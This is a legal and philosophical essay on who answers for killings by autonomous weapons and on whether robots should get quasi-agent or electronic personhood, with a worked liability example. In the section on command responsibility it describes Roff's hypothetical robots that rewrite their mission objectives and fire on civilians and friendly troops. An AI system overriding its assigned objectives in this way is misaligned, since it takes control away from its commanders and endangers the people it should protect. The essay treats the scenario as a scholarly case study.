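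People's attitudes are not evidence that a robot is guilty. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) suggests that people who blame a self-driving car may want to punish the company that made it, or may blame the car only in the way they would blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. And if survey participants want to punish a machine but believe that the punishment would neither deter it nor give it what it deserves, their wish is a weak argument for a new legal status.

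Participants in the two largest of these surveys were also responding to invented stories, and as far as the studies report, none were chosen because they had lost a relative to a weapon. The families of the soldiers in the column might want something quite different from a trial of the aircraft. Sparrow holds that they are entitled to know who is responsible for the deaths and what that person's reasons were, so investigators should begin with the people who sent the aircraft.

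## What the status does to human responsibility

In Sparrow's 2007 example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered. The engineers and the officer who launched it may each have a plausible excuse, since the engineers did not program it to kill prisoners and the officer did not order it to. Sparrow designed the example so that these excuses would hold, and he concluded that armies must not use such weapons at all.

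### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's premise is that in a just war, someone must be justly responsible for the deaths. He thinks respect for the enemy requires at least this, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. Responsibility also matters in practice, because soldiers have less reason to obey the laws of war if prosecutors cannot identify and prosecute those responsible for war crimes. Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines have the same defect, since nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

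He then rules out three candidates. The first is the programmer, who would be responsible if the bombing resulted from negligence. But if the manufacturer warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the responsibility by using it. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

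The second candidate is the commanding officer, whom armies prefer to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and answers for the deaths they cause. Sparrow accepts the same reasoning for the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007, but rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence but not determine what it does. An army also cannot treat the weapon's autonomy as a kind of inaccuracy, like the scatter of shells, while recommending the weapon as more precise than others.

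Sparrow excludes the third candidate for responsibility, the machine, because nobody can punish it. So either nobody is held responsible for the bombing, which is unfair to the victims, or the officer is unfairly held responsible for something he could not control.

Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement. Combat may become too fast for human reactions, and an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. Approval may also mean little, because a fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile is relying on the software that marked it.

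The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. If a woman hires a killer, both are guilty of murder, although the killer made up his own mind. A man who lends a gun to a neighbour he knows to be violent bears some responsibility for a shooting he did not want. A more defensible, narrower claim is that people are not responsible for an act they did not want, could not foresee and could not prevent. Whether this applies to the officer depends on what he knew about the aircraft and what he could have done about it.

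### Child soldiers

Sparrow explains the problem by comparing robots with child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions and is far more autonomous than any robot that existed when Sparrow wrote. But children do not fully understand the moral significance of killing, so it would be wrong to punish them as adults. The adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. A child assassin might be more likely to kill the intended victim than a bomb dropped from a great height, but she could decide to do something else. Sparrow concludes that when a child army kills civilians, nobody is responsible for their deaths.

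Sparrow places child soldiers between things with little or no autonomy and full moral agents. Whoever uses a thing with little or no autonomy, such as a rifle, is responsible for the result, while full moral agents answer for themselves. The actions of beings in between can no longer be attributed to the people who set them in motion, but these beings are not developed enough to answer for those actions. Sparrow expects robots to enter this middle region and finds it hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

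The quasi-agent of the 2008 study is in the same position, since it is enough of an agent to have some duties but not enough to bear full responsibility. Granting the status would therefore give Sparrow's problem a legal name but would not make anyone answerable for the deaths.

Quasi-agent status could also make responsibility unclear where it is now clear. Sparrow observes that people usually deal with machines that fall between tool and full agent by stipulating that each is one or the other, so that either the user or the machine is responsible. Current law does this when it classifies an armed robot as a weapon, because whatever the robot does then counts as something a person did with it. Quasi-agent status would remove that stipulation. A radar-hunting munition has no ends of its own, so on Sparrow's account its user is responsible for what it hits. If a statute called the munition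 a partial agent, the user's lawyer could argue that the user was no longer fully responsible.

### Answering for those one arms

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that some killings fall into Sparrow's responsibility gap. For example, two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully morally responsible for his death.

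They deny that child soldiers are a case of the same kind. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that has operated in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children committed, and would be even if they had not wanted atrocities. Someone who lets a learner driver drive off alone is negligent, although driving is permissible, and is responsible if he crashes, even if the learner was nearly competent. In the same way, people who send a robot to kill are responsible for what it does, even if it is nearly autonomous.

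This reply succeeds because the Bulger killers' parents had not given them a task or a weapon, whereas someone always arms and deploys a military robot. So if the comparison between robots and children holds, its main legal consequence should be a stricter duty on the adults in charge, not a share of duties for the robot.

Leveringhaus (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*. People who deploy such a weapon cannot know in advance exactly what it will do at a given moment, but they know it is likely to behave in ways they have not foreseen, and they choose to expose everyone in the area to that risk. The question is then whether taking the risk was reasonable or reckless. Robillard, who denies that there is a responsibility gap, also holds designers and users responsible.

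Leveringhaus adds that Sparrow considers only responsibility for past events. People can also be responsible for what happens next, as a lifeguard is for swimmers. An army can make an officer responsible for a robot in this way, provided the officer can watch what it does and override it.

Another of his replies is less helpful. According to one tradition in moral philosophy, whether a killing is permissible depends on whether the target is liable to attack, not on whether the attacker can answer for it. This may defeat Sparrow's premise when the robot kills enemy soldiers who are still fighting. But the soldiers in Sparrow's example have surrendered, so they are not liable to attack.

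Even if Leveringhaus is right about recklessness, an officer who took an unreasonable risk is guilty only of taking that risk, as is an equally reckless colleague whose aircraft harmed nobody. Neither intended to kill prisoners, so families who want to know who decided that their relatives should die may find that nobody did. Classifying the aircraft as a quasi-agent would give them a decision-maker in name only.

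### Deaths that nobody is to blame for

Some deaths may occur even though everyone took proper care. Simpson and Müller analyse them using a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability an engineered system ought to have. For a bridge, it might specify a life of a hundred years and vehicles of up to five tons. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry across and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector who approved it. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, and making it stronger would have wasted resources, nobody is at fault.

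For an armed robot, the tolerance level would be the standard for how reliably it must attack only combatants. Public authorities would be to blame if they failed to set a standard, engineers if they built a robot that fell short of it, and commanders if they used the robot outside its approved conditions. If the right standard allowed the robot to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller accept this result and call it a *blameworthiness gap*.

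They set two conditions for tolerating such deaths. The robots must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the remaining risk must be as low as technology allows.

Simpson and Müller use a numerical example to answer the objection that this is unfair because the robots remove the risk to one country's soldiers while the other country's civilians remain in danger. In a population of 20 million, each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would halve everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. A second would remove the risk for half the population and reduce it to 1 in a million for the other half, leaving 10. The second policy is unequal, but everyone is safer than before, and the less fortunate half are as safe as under the first. A third policy would reduce the expected deaths to 11 by almost eliminating the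 risk for 19 million people and raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. That would be objectionable, because it would make the risk to those million people five times what it was before. Simpson and Müller argue that using robots that meet their conditions resembles the second policy.

The comparison depends on what would have happened without the robots. If a government sends robots on raids for which it would never have risked soldiers, the villagers nearby face an additional danger. A tolerance level is also useful only if somebody can measure whether the robot meets it. This is harder for a robot controlled by an AI model than for a bridge, whose load engineers can calculate, because the robot will meet situations that nobody tested and a software update can make earlier tests irrelevant. A commander cannot claim that a death fell within the permitted rate without showing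 how often the robot makes mistakes.

Victims may also be owed compensation when nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of the malaria drug mefloquine, which can cause hallucinations. If it does so no more often than it should, its maker is not to blame for selling it, but may still owe compensation to a patient it harms. Similarly, a state could owe money to the family of a civilian killed by a robot even if no official did wrong. Treating the robot as a wrongdoer would add nothing to that payment, and would suggest a wrong where there was only a tolerated risk.

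### Command responsibility

Under the military law doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander can be guilty when subordinates commit a crime, even if the commander neither ordered nor wanted it. Besides the crime itself, international courts generally require three things. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish what they did. The commander must have known about the crime or had reason to know; the standard for military commanders in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court is "should have known". And the commander must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or have it punished. A captain would meet all three conditions if she learned that her platoon had shot prisoners, reported nothing, and put the same platoon in charge of more prisoners the next day.

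Roff, in *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, argues that the doctrine of command responsibility cannot apply to robots that learn. She imagines a war in 2034 in which several American robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. Roboticists would say that the commanding officer is responsible, because somebody gave the robots permission to act. Roff replies that the way such robots are programmed makes them impossible to control, so the commander lacks the knowledge and control that the doctrine requires. She concludes that nobody would be legally responsible for violations on the battlefield.

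One response would be strict liability, making the commander guilty whatever he knew or could have done. Roff rejects it because it would "vitiate the entire doctrine". The trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita supports her concern. His troops massacred civilians in the Philippines in 1945, while American attacks were disrupting his communications. An American military commission convicted him, and he was hanged in 1946. Critics have argued ever since that the commission punished him for his position rather than for anything he knew or failed to do. Later tribunals have required proof of knowledge and control, partly because a commander who will be convicted regardless has no reason to investigate rumours or discipline his troops.

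Roff is right that the doctrine of command responsibility does not fit, mainly because it requires subordinates who commit a crime, and the law treats a robot as a weapon, which cannot commit one. Lack of knowledge and control is a lesser obstacle. An officer who knows that robots of this type can rewrite their objectives already has some of the relevant knowledge, and may be able to exercise control by keeping the robots at the base.

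The best argument for quasi-agent status may be that it would stop commanders from escaping liability merely because robots had replaced their soldiers. If the law treated a robot as a subordinate that could commit crimes, prosecutors could charge its commander with failing to prevent them.

But prosecutors would first have to prove that the robot had committed a crime, including any intention the crime requires, and the defence could spend months disputing whether a machine intends anything. The commander's duty to punish subordinates would make no sense when applied to a robot. Quasi-agent status would also reduce the commander's role from making an attack to supervising an attacker.

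Charging the commander with his own attack is simpler. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Roff treats the commander's lack of control over the robots as a reason he is not responsible, but under the Protocol, sending out weapons he could not control may be what he did wrong.

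The criminal law still has a gap. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and judges have generally held that recklessness is not enough. An officer who launches an autonomous aircraft knowing there is a small but serious chance that it will bomb prisoners may therefore escape conviction if it kills them. If he had ignored similar warnings about a human platoon, a court could have convicted him because he should have known. Replacing soldiers with robots can thus lower the standard of care that the criminal law requires of commanders. A legislature can correct this without giving the robot a legal status, by making it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly, or to fail to stop one when there is reason to think it is attacking protected people.

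### The responsibility of states

A state can be responsible for a breach of international law even when no individual is guilty of a crime. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001. The conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A responsible state must stop the breach and make full reparation, which may mean restoring what it took, paying compensation or formally apologising.

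Leveringhaus illustrates this with the case of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant in Afghanistan who left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States compensated the people affected, although he had acted outside the chain of command. A state can likewise compensate people harmed by a malfunctioning robot.

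This answers part of Sparrow's concern, since a state that admits an unlawful killing and explains how it happened has accepted responsibility for it. But families often have no way to compel the state to do so. Foreign states are usually immune from claims in national courts over what their armed forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. States also sometimes pay victims without admitting that they broke the law. And if the robot made an error that a careful soldier might also have made, it may be unclear whether the state broke the law. A domestic law that required payment for every civilian killed by an autonomous weapon, whether or not anyone was at fault, would deal with that last problem.

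Quasi-agent status could make such claims harder. A state might argue that the attack was the robot's own conduct and not that of its armed forces. The rule about exceeding authority should defeat that argument if the robot counts as part of those forces, but while the robot is only a weapon, the argument is not available in the first place. (Companies can shield their owners from liability in a similar way, which matters for the choice of legal form.)

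### Whether calling a machine an agent moves blame

A new status might change how people assign blame even if the statute says human responsibility is unaffected. Experiments give some reason to expect this, though the evidence is mixed. In Kim and Hinds's study of a delivery robot, participants blamed themselves and the other people involved less when the robot acted more autonomously.

The military evidence points the other way. Kneer and Christen's participants held both the AI pilot and the general who sent it responsible, and they held the general *more* responsible than when the pilot was human. Apparently they did not think that the machine's responsibility reduced the general's. Perhaps they thought sending a machine was itself a questionable decision.

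*It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (Joo 2024) offers a possible explanation for the difference. The psychologist Minjoo Joo used civilian cases of wrongdoing that involved AI, and in some versions gave the AI a name, an age and a hobby to make it seem more like it had a mind. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. They also gave the company a smaller share of the blame when they had to divide it among those involved, but they did not blame the company less when they rated each party separately.

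If this result holds for weapons, the effect of quasi-agent status would depend on how an investigation frames its questions. When a court divides liability into percentages, as courts do in some product cases, the shares must add up to a fixed total, so including the robot would tend to reduce the shares of the manufacturer and the army. This effect would be weaker in a criminal court that considers each defendant separately. A commission of inquiry could reduce the risk by first asking what each official knew and did, and only then discussing the machine's "decision".

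These experiments do not isolate the effect of a legal label. Kim and Hinds changed how the robot behaved, Kneer and Christen replaced a human pilot with an artificial one, and Joo changed how human the AI seemed. A better test of the label would give every participant the same account of a robot killing civilians, but tell half of them that the robot is legally a weapon and the other half that it is legally a quasi-agent. Participants would then rate how responsible the commander, the manufacturer and the state each are. Military officers and judges would apply the law, so it would be sensible to run the test on them before passing it.

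### The position of states

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under another, states should not anthropomorphise these technologies in making policy. The principles are not binding, but they conflict with any version of quasi-agent status that would let a robot be held responsible for a killing in place of a human. The warning about anthropomorphism also counts against modelling a robot's legal status on that of children.

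The convention's expert group later turned the first principle into draft rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating draft as of 18 December 2025, stated that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". It said that all three remain responsible at all times for their decisions about autonomous weapons and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. States would have to investigate possible violations and ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They should also give personnel understandable controls and train them in what the weapon can and cannot do.

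The wording makes people responsible for their *decisions*. That covers the officer who chose to launch the aircraft, but Sparrow's difficulty concerns deaths that no human decided on. The draft dealt with those deaths indirectly, by requiring or recommending measures that would make them less likely. It prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also said states should ensure that a weapon cannot do what Roff's robots did, which was to change their own mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

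The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), welcomed the clause on machines but argued that responsibility can be meaningful only if humans have meaningful control over the weapon. This response to the draft is right, because always holding the commander responsible is fair only if the commander can understand and stop the weapon. Otherwise, the rule is unjust to officers in the way Sparrow described.

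Later negotiations weakened some of these safeguards. On 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep the provisions requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group adopted its report by consensus three days later. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua about a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that on the last day American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that humans review targets selected by an AI system before an attack.

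These deletions matter for responsibility because an officer who has reviewed a target, or who can predict what the weapon will do, knows enough to be blamed fairly. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey also said that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" raises a further difficulty for assigning responsibility. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the component that identifies the target may change with the circumstances. One unit might run the radar, another the software and a third the missiles, and each could say that it did not deploy the weapon. The army should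 have to name, before each operation, an officer who answers for the whole combination and has the authority to shut it down. This would be a better solution than making the system itself responsible.

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. The convention works by consensus, and according to JURIST, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the 128 member states from agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, they gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Until then,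 no new treaty prevents a legislature from creating quasi-agent status for an armed robot, although a state that used the status to shift accountability to the machine would contradict a principle it endorsed in 2019.

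## Choosing a legal form, with one incident worked through

A legislature creating quasi-agent status would have to choose a particular legal form for it. For someone whose house a robot has destroyed, the forms differ mainly in what the robot can own, what it can owe, and what anyone can sue it for.

### Forms that leave the robot an object

The law currently treats an armed robot as a product when its manufacturer sells it and as a weapon when an army uses it. The robot has no property or legal obligations, so a victim has to sue a human being, a company or a state. If the harm can't be traced to any of these, lawyers call the event an "act of god", as Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025).

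Some lawsuits seem to name an object as the defendant, as in the 1828 American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. Alexander and colleagues point out that such a case gives a court authority over property whose owner is absent or unknown, and that the casks have no legal responsibility. A similar case might let a victim have a robot seized and sold, but the sale would raise no more than the robot was worth.

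The law could also make the robot an *agent without personality*, meaning an agent that is not a legal person. The state would authorise the robot to act for it and would be bound by the result. A statute could give the robot duties without rights, but because the robot would still own nothing, somebody else would have to pay for any breach. This form suits a supply robot that orders fuel. It adds little after a wrongful attack, because a state is already responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not they use a robot.

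### A slave's fund

Pagallo has explored a digital version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master owned but let a slave manage and trade with. If the slave ran up debts, creditors sued the master, who normally had to pay no more than the fund was worth. A digital peculium would put money behind a robot's agreements and limit how much its owner could lose through its decisions.

The Roman limit on liability did not protect a master who had told the slave to make the deal. An army orders its robots into action, so it would have a poor case for limited liability even under the Roman rules. Creditors had reason to be wary of the limit, because the master could first deduct whatever the slave owed him.

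The peculium was mainly a device for contracts. If a slave injured someone, the master could either pay the damages or hand over the slave, which Roman lawyers called *noxal surrender*. A master who had known about the wrong and could have prevented it lost this choice and had to pay in full. Applied to robots, noxal surrender would limit the victim's claim to the value of the machine, which would be almost nothing for a loitering munition because it destroys itself when it strikes.

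### Partial capacity and graded personhood

The German legal category of *partial legal capacity* (Teilrechtsfähigkeit) comes closer to the quasi-agent of the 2008 study. An entity with this status can hold some rights and duties without being a full legal person. For example, an unborn child can inherit if it is later born alive. In 2001, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an ordinary partnership could have its own rights and duties in dealings with others. The legal scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer has proposed partial capacity for intelligent machines, limited to what they need to function as sophisticated servants. A court might then treat a robot as its owner's assistant under the rules on employers' liability, without allowing it to own property or protecting it from being switched off by its owner.

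Another legal scholar, Diana Mocanu, combines the German category with Kurki's view that legal personhood is a bundle of separate positions. A legislature could grant these positions one at a time, so personhood would come in degrees.

These ideas conflict with a common statement of the law. In a 2015 case that Alexander and colleagues quote, a New York judge wrote that there is "no 'in-between' position of personhood". The German examples show that a legal system can create such positions. But the word "graded" may mislead drafters, because it suggests that robots rise in status as they become more capable. Suppose one robot has only the power to order fuel, and another has only an immunity against orders to attack civilians. Asking which is more of a person would be pointless. A statute should therefore list the legal positions it grants without assigning a grade of personhood.

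### Two kinds of full legal person

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates a *fictional person*, such as a company, and can dissolve it. A *non-fictional person*, such as a human being, exists independently of the law, which only recognises that existence. For this second status they use the United Nations term *legal identity*. It normally begins with birth registration and brings basic rights such as the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

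They think the law can probably manage today's disputes while treating AI systems as objects, but they expect trouble with some future systems. People may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, and neither is possible with an object. If courts made a new exception each time, the law would become harder to predict and different areas of it would conflict.

This is a serious argument about companion robots, but it hardly applies to weapons, because few people will want to marry one. Legal identity would also defeat the purpose of having an armed robot. Freedom from slavery would prevent the army from owning it, and a right to life would prevent the army from scrapping it to save on storage. Of these legal forms, only legal identity is meant mainly to protect its holder. The others are instrumental, so they are justified only if they are useful to people.

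A robot that was a full legal person of the fictional kind would be more like a company. It could own money, sign contracts and be a defendant in court under its own name.

| Form | What the robot could own | What it could owe | What a victim could sue it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product or weapon | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; the victim sues the manufacturer, user or state |
| Agent without personality | Nothing | At most, duties whose breach others pay for | Nothing; the victim sues whoever the robot acts for |
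| Roman slave with a fund | Nothing; it manages its owner's fund | Debts that its owner pays, normally up to the value of the fund | Nothing; the victim sues the owner, who may surrender the robot instead of paying |
| Partial legal capacity | Only what the law allows for its function | Only duties tied to its function | Only matters within its capacity |
| Graded personhood | Depends on the positions granted | Depends on the positions granted | Depends on the positions granted |
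| Full legal person, like a company | Money and other property | Debts and compensation | Any civil wrong, up to the value of its assets |
| Legal identity, like a human being | Property, including whatever it earns | The duties of a human adult, if it is capable of them | Any civil wrong, up to the value of its assets |

### Europe's electronic persons

The best-known official proposal to make robots legal persons is a resolution on civil law and robotics, which the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund. It also suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons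 responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution created no law, and its principles concerned robots for civil use.

*Robot as Legal Person* (Avila Negri, 2021) lists the features that defined a smart robot in the resolution. It has sensors and exchanges data with its environment, learns from experience, has a physical form, adapts, and is not alive in the biological sense. An armed robot that learned from its missions would meet this definition. But a robot could have all of these features and still be unable to pay for damage, which an electronic person was supposed to do.

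Avila Negri objects that the proposal treated personhood as an automatic consequence of a liability problem. Supporters of personhood often argue that existing law cannot deal with robots because they behave unpredictably, but machines under direct human control can also produce results that nobody predicted. Even if unpredictable machines require new rules about who pays, those rules can name a manufacturer or an owner.

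In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose electronic personhood. They rejected three models for the status. Treating robots as persons in the way humans are would give them a claim to human rights. Modelling their status on that of companies would require human beings behind them to represent and direct them. The experts thought the third model, a trust in which a trustee manages property for others, would ultimately need a human being too. They also said that the proposal overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do.

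The Commission never proposed the status. In 2019, an expert group it had set up concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause can and should be attributed to existing persons or bodies. The Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution asking for new liability rules that would start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

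Since then, EU law has developed through product liability. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the basic rules date from 1985 and lawmakers updated them in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new version, Directive 2024/2853, into national law. The directive treats software as a product. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of any ability to keep learning after its sale. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume one. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses.

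The directive is of limited use for armed robots because it makes manufacturers pay for defects, and a robot that works as its designers intended may still kill the wrong people if an officer sends it to the wrong village.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that somebody's fault caused the harm. It later withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) covers the resulting gaps in a conversation with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in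 your house, we never call it innovative." Her comparison treats AI as a product rather than as an electronic person, the idea raised in 2017.

### Whether electronic persons would shield people

The most influential argument against electronic persons comes from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who replied to the Parliament in 2017. They accept that a legislature can make anything a legal person and choose which rights and duties to include. But they ask whether doing so would help the people the law already serves. They think it would mostly help people who want to avoid paying for harm. If a robot can be liable in its own name, its owners have a reason to carry out their riskiest activities through robots that hold little money.

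When people abuse a company in this way, courts can "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the company's separate personality and making the people behind it pay. But courts rarely do this, and it works only if there are people behind the legal person. A robot may have no human directing it once it is running.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant illustrate the danger with the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states controlled the price of tin. In 1985, the price collapsed and the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states in England and lost, because the council was a separate legal person and the debts belonged to it alone. The case is a particularly good warning about armed robots because the states that escaped liability had created the legal person themselves, and a state that made its own weapons into legal persons would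 be in the same position.

One reply is that the problem is a lack of money, which a legislature can correct. It could register a robot as a legal person only if the robot had enough capital or insurance to cover the worst harm it was likely to cause. The Parliament's resolution included compulsory insurance among its options, and Solum suggested in 1992 that an AI trustee could insure itself.

The reply refutes the claim that electronic persons *must* shield people from liability. If the robot had enough capital or insurance, victims would receive as much as they would from a solvent owner, and perhaps sooner. But the legislature could require the owner to hold the same capital or insurance without making the robot a person. The treaties on nuclear accidents similarly make the operator of a power plant liable without proof of fault and require it to have insurance or other financial security,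 so victims know whom to sue even though the reactor is not a legal person.

A supporter of electronic persons therefore needs to show another benefit. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) suggests that personhood might influence the machine itself. An AI agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might give it a reason to obey the law, even if it felt no fear. For instance, a judge might cut off a lawbreaking agent's access to computing power. The article acknowledges that much more work is needed to find out whether such incentives would change an AI system's behavior.

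For a weapon, the drawbacks outweigh this benefit. The army would have to build a robot that wanted resources for its own goals, which is as dangerous as giving it a motive to avoid destruction. A judge who cut off its computing power would also disable the state's weapon, perhaps in the middle of a war.

### American laws against AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023), Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. AI Frontiers counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022.

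Supporters of the early bills mainly wanted to stop courts and local governments from giving rights to rivers and animals, and the bills had little to do with robots. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, and the same list includes bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee's law instead changes the definition of "person" in the state's code to exclude artificial intelligence, software, computer hardware and any type of machine, according to a summary by the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

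Newer bills would also assign liability. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, and would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. The owner or user would be responsible for harm, and the developer or manufacturer could be liable for defects. A developer could not escape liability merely by calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained". The Ohio House of Representatives lists the bill as in committee.

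The Ohio bill also addresses an existing version of the Bryson, Diamantis and Grant problem, in which a parent company puts its AI system into a subsidiary with almost no money. Under the bill, victims could hold the parent liable if they showed that it had left the subsidiary short of capital to avoid paying damages. A Missouri bill would likewise let courts pierce the corporate veil in such cases.

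In September 2026, Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, proposed a Kentucky law that would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The aim is to ensure that people cannot escape criminal responsibility just because they used AI to carry out the crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

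A law can deny that AI is a person without stopping people from using AI to avoid liability. Utah's section only denies personhood. It prevents an owner from arguing that the robot is the proper defendant, but it contains no rule about who must compensate a victim. A law could instead make owners fully liable whatever status a robot might later acquire, without denying that AI is a person.

Critics think the bans are premature. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) points out that none expires or provides for a scientific review, and suggests that Oklahoma's bill, which passed the state House 94 to 2, could have included a ten-year limit. The bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and a temporary ban would do that just as well. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court,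 arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

The criticism is strongest where a bill declares that AI systems are not conscious, since a vote cannot settle that. It is weaker for armed robots, because a ban excludes only legal forms that victims do not need. These laws would in any case have little effect on the US armed forces, because a state legislature cannot decide the status of a federal weapon. A proposal for quasi-agent status in the military would have to go to Congress.

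### An invented incident

The following incident and its figures are invented. A private company is licensed to guard a port with an armed robot. One night, the robot mistakes a line of grain lorries for an attack and fires on them, killing two drivers and destroying the lorries and a warehouse. A court values the whole loss, including compensation for the deaths, at $12 million.

Before each deployment, the company could have paid a technician to recalibrate the robot's cameras and a guard to check the approach roads. This extra care would have cost $5,000 and cut the chance of a wrongful strike from 1 in 1,000 per deployment to 1 in 2,000.

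Suppose first that the robot is a product and the company is liable for the whole loss. Without extra care, the company pays an average of $12 million ÷ 1,000 = $12,000 per deployment. With extra care, the average falls to $12 million ÷ 2,000 = $6,000. Extra care saves $6,000 and costs $5,000, so a company that thinks only about money will pay for it.

Now suppose that the robot is an electronic person with a fund of $2 million, which the company must refill after a claim, and that victims can sue only the robot. The company's expected payment is $2,000 without care and $1,000 with it. Care still costs $5,000 but now saves only $1,000, so the company skips it. After the strike, the victims receive $2 million, and $10 million of their losses goes unpaid. The arrangement has also made the strike more likely.

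If the fund contains *F* dollars, and *F* is no more than the $12 million loss, care saves the company *F*/1,000 − *F*/2,000 = *F*/2,000. This is more than the $5,000 cost of care only if *F* is more than $10 million.

| Most the company can lose | Expected payment without care | Expected payment with care | Saving from care | Does $5,000 of care pay? | Victims' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
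| $2 million | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | No | $10 million |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | It breaks even | $2 million |
| $11 million | $11,000 | $5,500 | $5,500 | Yes | $1 million |
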